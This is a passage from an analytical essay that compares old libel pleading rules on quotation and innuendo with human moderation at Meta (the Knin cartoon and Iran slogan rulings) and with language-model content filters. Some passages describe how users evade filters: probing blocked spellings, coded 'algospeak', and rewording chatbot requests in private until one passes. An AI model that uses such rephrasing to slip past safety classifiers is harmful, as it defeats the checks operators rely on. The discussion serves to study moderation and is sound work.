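1. The outside facts, such as the staff's agreement to call the party "the budget meeting".
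2. The exact words, with a statement that the colleague was talking about the party.
3. The innuendo: "meaning that Anna's party is on Friday".

The jury would then decide whether the staff had made this agreement, whether the colleague had spoken the words, and whether the words had the meaning claimed. In terms of *V*(*m*, *c*), the claim sets out the message *m* and the relevant part of the context *c* separately, and each side can dispute either.

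Real insults depended on outside facts in the same way. British History Online's *593 Sherard v Mynne* describes a dinner with the judges at Oakham in 1635, at which a man called Mynne allegedly threatened to pull off Lord Sherard's "Peacock's tayle". A guest would have to know Sherard's coat of arms to recognise this as an insult to his rank.

In *State v. Neese* (1818), a case before the Supreme Court of North Carolina, the charge did not explain what the defendant's words meant. Sampson Neese, a farmer, had nailed a notice to a tree beside a public road. It said that he had come across Betsey Holt and a Black boy in a field, "busily engaged", and that a certain circumstance would show for itself in time. Every reader would have understood that Neese was accusing her of having sex with the boy and predicting a pregnancy. A jury convicted him of libel.

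Judge Seawell overturned the conviction. The charge quoted the whole notice, and an innuendo identified the woman as Elizabeth Holt, but the charge did not state what Neese was hinting at. Seawell held that openly defamatory words needed no explanation. If a writer used allusion or irony, however, the charge had to state the unspoken fact and connect the words to it, even if "the whole world" would understand them the same way. He reasoned that a guilty verdict confirms only what the charge alleges. Since this charge did not allege that Neese had meant anything sexual, the jury had not found that he did, and the court could not punish him for it. Seawell evidently understood the notice himself, because he referred to "the punishment he so richly deserves".

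In *Patterson v. Edwards*, an Illinois case of 1845, Koerner wrote that the function of an innuendo is "to explain, not to extend", a phrase that courts often repeated. An innuendo could connect the quoted words to facts stated elsewhere in the claim, but it could not add an accusation that neither the words nor those facts contained. In the office example, the innuendo about the party would fail if the claim didn't mention the staff's agreement, because the court would have only the plaintiff's assertion that "budget meeting" meant "party".

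Mrs Patterson had said that Mrs Edwards had raised a family of children by a Black man. The claim included the explanation that this meant adultery or fornication, and the jury awarded $220. Koerner reversed the judgment because the claim did not describe Mrs Edwards's domestic circumstances at the time, and he could easily imagine circumstances in which the words would not be slanderous. The claim also did not include an allegation that the people present had understood the words as slander.

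The quotation rule also caused a problem because the claim said that Mrs Edwards had "raised a family of children" by the man, while the witnesses remembered Mrs Patterson saying that she had "had children" by him. Koerner held that a plaintiff had to prove enough of the quoted words to support the case, and could not rely on equivalent ones. Even this was more lenient than the approach of English courts, which had once rejected claims over the slightest omission or addition.

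Koerner also required the plaintiff to rule out every innocent explanation that a reader might reasonably think of. This brought back much of the mildest-sense rule ten years after Gibson had declared it obsolete, but as a requirement about what the claim had to contain, so a plaintiff could correct a defective claim. Koerner gave the Edwardses permission to do so. Holt, by contrast, could not have changed the meaning the court gave to the words about the cleaver.

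Gibson was less impressed by the limits on innuendo. The usual example was "you are forsworn", which counted as an accusation of perjury only if the plaintiff's claim stated that the conversation had been about an oath in court. Otherwise the jury would have to decide whether the lie amounted to perjury in law, which was a question for the judge. Gibson did not much object to the rule but called the reason for it "purely theoretic", because judges already guided juries through mixed questions of law and fact easily enough.

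### Words in a foreign language

A translation gives only equivalent words, so under the quotation rule a plaintiff insulted in another language could not rely on a translation alone. In the leading case, *Zenobio v Axtell* (1795), the English judge Lord Kenyon held that a claim over a foreign-language libel had to give the original text together with a translation. American courts applied the same rule to speech. In the New York case of *Wormouth v Cramer*, the plaintiff's claim gave the slander in English, but it turned out that the defendant had spoken German. The plaintiff lost because a claim had to quote the words that the witnesses would prove, and nobody had heard the defendant say the English words.

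In *Zeig v. Ort*, a Wisconsin case of 1850, Jackson followed these decisions on nearly identical facts and also required the claim to state that the people who heard the foreign words understood them. Jackson cited a case from Monmouthshire, on the border between England and Wales, in which a plaintiff won a verdict over some Welsh words, but the court refused to give judgment because the claim did not say that any of the listeners knew Welsh. This requirement follows from what defamation is, since words that no listener understands can't lower anybody's opinion of the person they describe.

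The plaintiff also had to prove that the translation was correct. In *Romano v. DeVito*, a Massachusetts case described by Lathrop (1906), the defendant had spoken Italian, but the original claim was entirely in English. The trial went ahead through an interpreter, and at the end of the plaintiff's evidence his lawyer submitted a new claim with the Italian words and their English meaning. This was too late because nobody had given evidence that the translation was correct. The judge ordered a verdict for the defendant, and the higher court agreed.

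These rules must have defeated some honest plaintiffs. But they ensured that the court saw both the original and the translation, and that the defendant could challenge the translation. A content filter that scores only a translation lacks this check.

### From Bradlaugh's pamphlet to modern claims

In the ordinary courts, the principle that the judges had stated in 1710 could still overturn a conviction more than 150 years later. In 1877 a jury convicted the freethinkers Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant of publishing an obscene libel because they had republished *Fruits of Philosophy*, an American pamphlet about birth control. In *Bradlaugh v The Queen* (1878), the Court of Appeal accepted much the same objection that Sacheverell had raised without success. It quashed the conviction because the indictment named the pamphlet but did not quote the words that the prosecution considered obscene.

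Quoting an entire obscene book in an indictment is impractical, and it puts the obscene text into the court's own records. Parliament therefore relaxed the exact-words rule for obscene libel in the Law of Libel Amendment Act 1888. A prosecutor could now deposit a copy of the book with the court and identify the offending passages by page and line. This still served the purpose of quotation, which was to show the accused exactly which words they had to defend.

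English civil courts still apply the quotation rule. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 53B*, a person suing for libel or slander must set out the precise words, or attach them separately if they are too long. The claimant must also state when, how and to whom the defendant published them, and what they meant to ordinary readers. If the claimant alleges an innuendo, a meaning understood only by people who knew certain outside facts, the claimant must state that meaning and identify those facts. *The Civil Procedure Rules 1998* (1998) already contained a similar requirement for any meaning other than the ordinary one.

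This makes innuendo narrower than it was in Neese's day. A hint that any reader can pick up from the words alone is now part of their ordinary meaning. An English court would probably read Neese's notice this way, without needing outside facts to explain what the two people in the field were doing.

In *Jamie Hodges v Christopher Naish* (Parkes, 2021), Hodges, a well-known Irish dancer, sued Naish, a fellow dancer and former business partner, in March 2019 over things Naish had allegedly said about him. Hodges's lawyer pleaded only the gist, in indirect speech. Judge Parkes wrote that this is never enough, partly because the gist "can be hard to distinguish" from a claim about what the words meant. A summary such as "he said that I was dishonest" combines what a person heard with how they interpreted it, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

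The mistake disrupted the rest of the case. Naish's lawyers replied to the defective claim instead of asking the court to strike it out, and their reply was also confused. One judge cancelled a trial planned for June 2020 and told the two sides to draw up a table of the alleged words and the meaning each side gave them. The court then had to postpone another hearing arranged for that November. Parkes made Hodges rewrite the claim with the actual words, and gave judgment in July 2021, more than two years after the case began.

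Once the exact words are established, a court can often decide their ordinary meaning fairly quickly. In the Court of Appeal judgment *John Alexander Melvin Hemming v Sonia Vanessa Poulton & Ors*, Warby (2025) explains that the judge considers what impression the statement would make on an ordinary reasonable reader. In most cases, the statement itself is the only evidence allowed on this question, so a judge can sometimes answer it from written arguments without a hearing. The writer's private intention does not matter. Odgers had already stated this in a heading in the 1880s, whereas Gibson had asked how the speaker actually used the words.

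Innuendo takes longer to decide because it depends on what particular readers knew. One of the statements in Hemming's case did not name him, but he argued that many of the defendant's followers would have recognised him. He listed four facts they would have known, including that he was already suing her, and submitted three witness statements about the innuendo meanings. The defendant replied that the statement was about someone else. Warby warned against settling such questions in a short preliminary trial, since they often depend on disputed evidence from witnesses.

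### How far a filter resembles a court

The closest legal equivalent of a word list is much older than either rule. Martin describes early laws that set fixed payments for insults. Calling somebody a "wolf" or a "hare" cost three shillings, while falsely accusing a woman of unchastity cost 45. Unlike the fine for "wolf", which applied to a particular word, the fine for the false accusation applied however the speaker phrased it, so somebody still had to interpret what people said.

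The mildest-sense rule does resemble a literal filter in one respect, which is that both miss harm that the speaker has only implied. The comparison becomes clearer if we write *R* for the set of meanings that a message could reasonably have in its context, *h*(*r*) for the harm in a meaning *r*, and *τ* for the threshold above which a court or filter acts. The three possible policies are then

$$\min_{r \in R} h(r) > \tau \qquad\qquad h(r^*) > \tau \qquad\qquad \max_{r \in R} h(r) > \tau$$

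Under the policy on the left, the mildest-sense rule, the court or filter acts only if even the mildest meaning is harmful, as in *Holt v Astrigg*. The policy in the middle is the modern legal test and uses *r*\*, the meaning an ordinary reader would choose. Under the policy on the right, one harmful meaning is enough. For example, "Keep Anna out of the kitchen until four" could be about a wet floor or a party. The left policy would always allow it, the right policy would always block it, and the middle policy would depend on context, such as whether it was Anna's birthday. An operator who runs Qwen3Guard in loose mode, which lets "controversial" messages through, applies something like the mildest-sense rule.

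A word list follows none of these policies, because it doesn't work out what a message could mean. It blocks "the other party has signed the contract", which has no harmful reading and which a mildest-sense judge would have allowed. The old rule produced mainly misses, but a word list produces both misses and false alarms. The misses also have different causes. The judges in 1607 can hardly have believed that the cook might have survived. They understood the accusation and chose not to act on it, so later judges could correct the problem by changing the rule. When Llama Guard 3 missed most of Karne's indirect requests, its operator could not have fixed this by deciding that the guard should read more sensibly. The guard would have needed different training or more information.

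The quotation rule resembles a rule about what a filter's operator should record, not one about how the filter should read. A moderation log that contains only "hate speech, 0.93" has the same fault as Hodges's original claim, because it records somebody's interpretation but not the words themselves. If the log keeps the exact message, the language it was in and the messages around it, a person who hears an appeal can disagree with the filter's label.

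One of the dissenting peers' arguments, that the accused should know exactly which words had caused offence, is harder to apply to filters. Roblox's hash marks showed players which words were blocked, and some players used them to find a spelling that worked. A chat user can reword a message within seconds, while Sacheverell could not reword a sermon he had already published, so an operator has a reason to be vague that a prosecutor does not. The operator could limit this evasion by giving the exact words only to people who appeal, although this would leave many innocent users guessing.

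Courts also have far more time than chat filters. Hodges's case took over two years and concerned remarks to a handful of people. At one second per message, a person would need about 193 years to read the chat messages Roblox handles in a day. A court also sees only statements that somebody thought harmful enough to sue or prosecute over, so a much larger share of them are harmful than in ordinary chat, and false alarms are less of a problem.

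The courts' greatest advantage in dealing with disguised meaning was that they could question the audience. Witnesses could say whether they knew Welsh, recognised the coat of arms or had heard about the earlier quarrel. There are no such witnesses when a filter checks a message before anyone receives it. On a chatbot, however, the audience is the language model. Its answer is evidence of how it interpreted the request, and an output filter can read that answer.

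## Human moderators and the Oversight Board's rulings on context

Social networks also employ people to judge posts. Like a court, a moderator can recognise a hint or a figure of speech, but a moderator has to decide quickly and follow written instructions. Some of the fullest public accounts of how these decisions go wrong come from the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta, but its wider recommendations do not. In one of its cases, reviewers left up a cartoon that attacked an ethnic group through allusion. In another, a reviewer took down a protest slogan because, taken literally, it wished a man dead.

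### The Knin cartoon

In December 2021, a Facebook page that described itself as a Croatian news portal posted an edited version of Disney's cartoon "The Pied Piper". The Oversight Board's June 2022 decision, *Knin cartoon*, describes a video in which nobody mentions Serbs. Rats who want a "pure rat country" harass the people of a city until a piper lures the rats into a tractor, and they disappear for ever.

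A viewer has to recognise several details to see that the rats are Serbs and that the happy ending celebrates their expulsion. The city is Knin instead of Hamelin, and Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb state until 1995, when Croatian forces retook it in an operation that reportedly led to the killing and displacement of Serb civilians. The piper comes from Čavoglave, the home village of a singer known for an anti-Serb war song. The rats' favourite song commemorates a Serbian resistance leader of the Second World War. The tractor alludes to the Serbs who fled on tractors, and people have used such references as a taunt ever since.

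Many viewers understood this. The video had over 380,000 views, and viewers reported it 397 times, including 362 times for hate speech. But human reviewers, all Croatian speakers, assessed it about 40 times and found nothing wrong with it, and none passed it to Meta's specialist teams. After enough of these verdicts, an automatic system began rejecting new reports without sending them to a person.

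Meta told the Oversight Board that it instructs reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent. In its earlier decisions, Meta had assumed that the policy's wording did not cover attacks on a group identified only by implication. The Board concluded that the reviewers were probably looking for an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. This is an inference from their verdicts and instructions, since the Board's decision does not give the reviewers' reasons.

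The number of verdicts supports the inference. If each decision independently had a 10% chance of going the other way, all 40 would pass the cartoon only about 1.5% of the time (0.9 to the power of 40). The Board picks unusual cases, so a long run of errors is less surprising than in a random sample, but a shared instruction is still a better explanation than 40 separate lapses. If the instruction was the cause, sending the cartoon to more reviewers with the same instruction would not have helped.

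Meta's policy staff were unsure too. In January 2022 they removed the video for violating the "spirit" of the hate-speech policy but not its letter, then decided that it violated the letter as well. The Board agreed that it violated the letter, because the policy banned comparing ethnic groups to inferior animals and did not require anyone to name the group. The Board also found that the video contained a veiled threat. Meta disagreed, saying that a veiled threat would require a more overt connection between the rats and the violent expulsion of Serbs, although its own rules covered coded threats that refer to past violence.

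The Board recommended that Meta tell reviewers that an implicit reference counts if people would reasonably understand it. This standard is close to the ordinary-reader test in modern libel law.

### The Iran protest slogan

In July 2022, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Khamenei, with his beard forming a fist around a blindfolded woman in a hijab. The Farsi caption applied the phrase "marg bar" to the "anti-women Islamic government" and to Khamenei. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters often use it to mean "down with", as the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) explains.

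Another user reported the post, and a reviewer removed it as a threat of violence. The removal automatically barred the author from creating posts for seven days and from taking part in groups for 30. Meta's software closed the author's appeal without anyone reading it. Meta restored the post in August, after the Board took up the case. By then the author had served both penalties, and the July "National Day of Hijab and Chastity", around which critics of the government organise protests, had passed.

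The reviewer had followed the instructions correctly. Meta generally allows "death to" statements because it regards them as exaggeration. But its internal guidance makes an exception for "high-risk persons", a confidential list of categories that includes heads of state, activists, journalists and people with a history of assassination attempts. The rule was

$$\text{remove} \iff (\text{message says “death to”}) \;\text{and}\; (\text{target is high-risk})$$

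A reviewer can apply the first condition by matching words against a list, but needs some knowledge to apply the second. Nothing else in the post, including the cartoon and the criticism of the hijab laws, could change the verdict.

Meta already knew how protesters used the slogan, but the instructions given to the reviewer of the July post did not account for this use. The company had temporarily allowed the slogan three times, during protests over fuel prices in 2019 and during an election and protests over water shortages in 2021. Only its internal policy teams could grant these exceptions, and they had become more reluctant after public criticism of a similar one. In September 2022, however, Meta allowed Iranians to write that they would kill whoever killed their sister or brother, which is a more direct threat than "death to".

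The Oversight Board ruled that the post was political rhetoric and not a threat, and that no universal rule on "death to" could work. "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" ("death to Salman Rushdie"), for example, would be much more dangerous, given the religious ruling against the novelist and the attempts on his life. The Board wanted reviewers to consider how people had used a phrase in the past, whether the post as a whole criticised a government, and whether protests were under way.

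Meta accepted the Board's guidance on the slogan in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran’s Supreme Leader*, but added that its limited ability to know anyone's intent makes it hard to decide when and where to allow such statements.

### What reviewers have to work with

The two decisions show a miss and a false alarm, but not how often either happens, because the Board selects cases that raise difficult questions. They do show a lot about reviewers' working conditions.

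Reviewers have a lot of rules to apply. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. At 250 words a minute, reading Meta's once would take an hour and three-quarters. Reviewers also receive internal guidance, such as the high-risk list, which users can't see.

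Human moderators have little time for each post. The Knin decision mentions the volume of content that reviewers assess each day but doesn't give a figure. A reviewer who handled 300 items in an eight-hour shift, for example, would have 96 seconds for each, and the cartoon lasts 130 seconds. Some companies limit viewing time explicitly. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional reviewers in a study by the advertising-technology firm Zefr watched only the first minute of longer videos. A reviewer who stopped the cartoon after a minute would have missed the tractor at the end.

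Front-line reviewers also have less context than others at the company, and Meta told the Board that they cannot analyze it the way its policy teams do. They can escalate a difficult post to specialists, and Meta encourages them to do so when they are in doubt. But a reviewer who is confident that the rules require an explicit comparison would have no such doubt about a post without one. Meta also encourages reviewers to escalate posts that are "trending", but it gave them no clear threshold for this. In the Knin case, the Board suspected that the automatic rejection of repeat reports had also hidden how many people were complaining.

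Appeals are an unreliable remedy. Meta's software ranks them by signals such as how far a post has spread and how severe the alleged violation is, and closes those that score too low. At the time of the Iran case, these signals did not include the sensitivity of the topic or the likelihood that the reviewer had made a mistake. The Board asked Meta to add both.

ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a civil-society report on moderation by language models, calls human moderators vital for understanding context but notes that their work is costly, hard to scale and often psychologically harmful. Companies therefore have reasons besides cost not to ask moderators to study every disturbing post at length.

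### Why consistent rules become literal

Meta told reviewers to ignore intent in order to avoid subjectivity and make decisions consistent. Users reasonably expect two identical posts to get the same verdict. A manager can more easily check whether a post contains the words "death to" than whether a reviewer judged its tone correctly. Rules written for many reviewers therefore tend to rely on features that everyone can see in the text.

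Such rules reduce disagreement but not necessarily error. Suppose ten reviewers watch the Knin cartoon. If they can use their own knowledge, seven might correctly remove it and three leave it up. If they must find an explicit mention of Serbs, all ten leave it up. Agreement rises from 70% to 100% while accuracy falls from 70% to zero, so a company that measured only agreement would conclude that its instructions had improved.

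Reviewers who are allowed to judge intent may also act on prejudice or political sympathy, and users can't predict the outcome. The Board applies a human-rights standard that rules on speech must not give enforcers unlimited discretion. It therefore asks Meta for clear rules, but also insists that any rule on "death to" must consider context. Rules can meet both demands by listing the kinds of context that count, as the Board's criteria for the Iranian slogan do, but each addition lengthens an already long policy.

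The Board also works under much easier conditions than a reviewer. In the Iran case, it sent Meta 29 written questions, received 162 public comments, and consulted linguists and researchers. It published its decision about six months after the user posted the cartoon. Its rulings show what a careful reader can find in a post, but nobody could review everything on Facebook that carefully.

In February, the Oversight Board (2026) overturned Meta's decisions to leave up two posts that used emojis to compare Black people to monkeys. It called on Meta to improve both human and automated moderation of "algospeak", coded language that people use to get past moderation.

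### Language models that apply a written policy

A language model can read all of a 26,000-word policy for every post without tiring, so companies hope it can take more context into account without becoming less consistent. Willner, a moderation specialist, describes such a classifier in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (2026). Like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, it reads a policy that the operator can edit without retraining the model. The underlying model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and answers in under a fifth of a second on one consumer graphics card.

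Willner's example is a filter that blocks requests for an AI system to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. He built it in about an hour, using real requests from X. He reports that it catches euphemisms, hypothetical questions, technical descriptions and requests in several languages, but lets through requests for new images of fictional characters.

This is promising but weak evidence about disguised requests. Willner co-founded Zentropi, the company that offers the tool. He had not tested the filter on a second dataset, where he expected it to be less accurate. His article gives no detection or false-alarm rate for the filter, and he acknowledges that its performance in several languages is hard to confirm. He also notes that the people making these requests were hardly trying to hide what they wanted, so the examples provide little evidence about people who try to disguise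 their requests.

Majumdar and colleagues, at research institutes in Germany and France, independently tested language models by giving them Bluesky's policy and comparing their verdicts with those of Bluesky's own moderation service. In that service, software applies six of the main labels and human moderators apply the other three, for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The table shows results on a random sample of 1,000 posts. Its last two columns convert the detection rates into approximate numbers of posts, using a total of 24 harmful posts because that fits all the rates, although the study reports 27 elsewhere.

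| System | Precision | Detection rate | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 15 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 14 | 31 |
| Bluesky's service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 3 | 0 |

Majumdar and colleagues emphasise that Gemini's F1 was nearly three times that of Bluesky's service, 0.60 against 0.22. The models found far more of the harmful posts, but they also flagged harmless ones, which Bluesky's service did not do in this sample. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts in ten months, or about 3.7 million a day. At its error rate in the sample, Gemini would wrongly flag nearly 50,000 of those a day, although this estimate is rough because it is based on 13 errors. Bluesky may have chosen to miss more harmful posts to avoid flagging harmless ones.

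The comparison also doesn't show that the models classify posts better than professional moderators. The study's co-authors chose the correct labels themselves, and Bluesky's results combine human and automated decisions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules it gives its human moderators, so the researchers gave the models detailed rules from the company whose software Bluesky uses. Adding detailed rules like these roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged, apparently because the rules include exceptions as well as prohibitions.

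Some models can't make use of a policy. A version of Llama Guard scored an F1 of only 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta had based it on, and supplying Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap. Even the better models may not use all the rules they receive. When the researchers asked two of them to cite the rules behind their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had already labelled, each left about half of the 177 rules uncited, though some of those rules may not have applied. The result fits the warning by Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, that a written policy alone can't fully govern how a model behaves.

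The Zefr study compared models with professional reviewers more directly, on 1,500 videos from 2024 and 2025. Levi and colleagues found the reviewers more accurate, especially in nuanced cases. The researchers work for a company that uses both human review and machine learning, and professional reviewers also supplied the correct answers, which may have favoured the reviewers being tested. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might do better. The task also involved little implied meaning, because the researchers broke each policy into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol.

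Judging reclaimed slurs depends much more on context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compared models' verdicts on tweets containing such words with those of human annotators, and found that neither general-purpose models nor models built for moderation were consistently better. WildGuard did worst, with an F1 score of 0% and agreement with the annotators no better than chance.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI models for moderation. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Oversight Board's four co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asked Meta to publish its test results.

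On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a public consultation, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*. The Board asks how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when a model should pass a case to a person, how users should be able to appeal, and how outsiders can audit the system. The Board has had early access to Meta's new system, but on confidential terms, so outsiders can't yet check how it would handle something like the Knin cartoon.

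In one response, CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, gives the example of a harmless-looking emoji that stands for Jews because of how its name sounds. CyberWell also wants models to examine comments, usernames and audio as well as the post itself. Examining comments could have helped in the Knin case, where they showed that viewers had understood the allusion.

### Where a request filter differs from a moderator

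A moderator judges what a published post does to its audience, while a filter on a chatbot judges what an answer would enable the user to do. Roughly,

$$\text{harm of a post} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j \qquad\qquad \text{harm of an answer} \approx p \cdot u$$

where *e*ⱼ is the post's effect on the *j*th of *n* people, *p* is the probability that the user will misuse the answer, and *u* is the harm this would add to what the user could do without it. A post does its harm through what people understand by it, so its meaning to them is the main question. A request does no harm by itself. If somebody asks a chatbot to translate "marg bar Khamenei", the words are as violent as they were on Facebook, but the translation gives the user no new power to hurt anyone.

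An operator can also estimate *u* from the answer without knowing the user's intent, which Meta said it had little ability to know. Detailed instructions for making a weapon are dangerous no matter who asked for them. A filter's task is closer to a moderator's when the user wants something to publish. If a user asks for the script of a cartoon about the rats of Knin, the filter has to judge the script's effect on an audience before there is an audience to report it or comment on it.

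Chatbot filters decide at once, usually in private conversations where nobody else sees a wrongly blocked question, and most users have no equivalent of the Oversight Board. In practice, though, moderation appeals may offer little more, as the Iranian user discovered. A chatbot user can at least rephrase a blocked question immediately, which is often quicker than appealing.

That remedy also helps people with harmful aims. Someone who tests a moderator's limits with real posts risks penalties, and other users can report the attempts. A chatbot user can try one wording after another in private and needs only one to succeed. An operator can suspend accounts for repeated attempts, but must then distinguish those attempts from an innocent user rewording a request out of frustration. A moderation system that makes few mistakes on ordinary posts could therefore do much worse as a request filter.

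Human moderators may also know the community they are moderating. They may remember last month's quarrel or recognise a joke from a shared background. A filter usually receives only the conversation and whatever the operator adds to it. But a moderator's knowledge doesn't help if the instructions forbid acting on it. In the Knin case, all the reviewers spoke Croatian, and many had probably heard of Serbs fleeing on tractors.

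Despite these objections, a moderator and a policy-reading filter have the same basic task. Both apply general written rules to a particular message with only part of its context, and both can fail because the rules require them to ignore something relevant. A perfectly obedient language model applying Meta's "death to" rule in July 2022 would have removed the Iranian post, just as the reviewer did. Willner says that his company trained CoPE to follow the text of a policy without strong assumptions of its own. This helps when the policy is good, but also makes the model more likely to reproduce a policy's mistakes.
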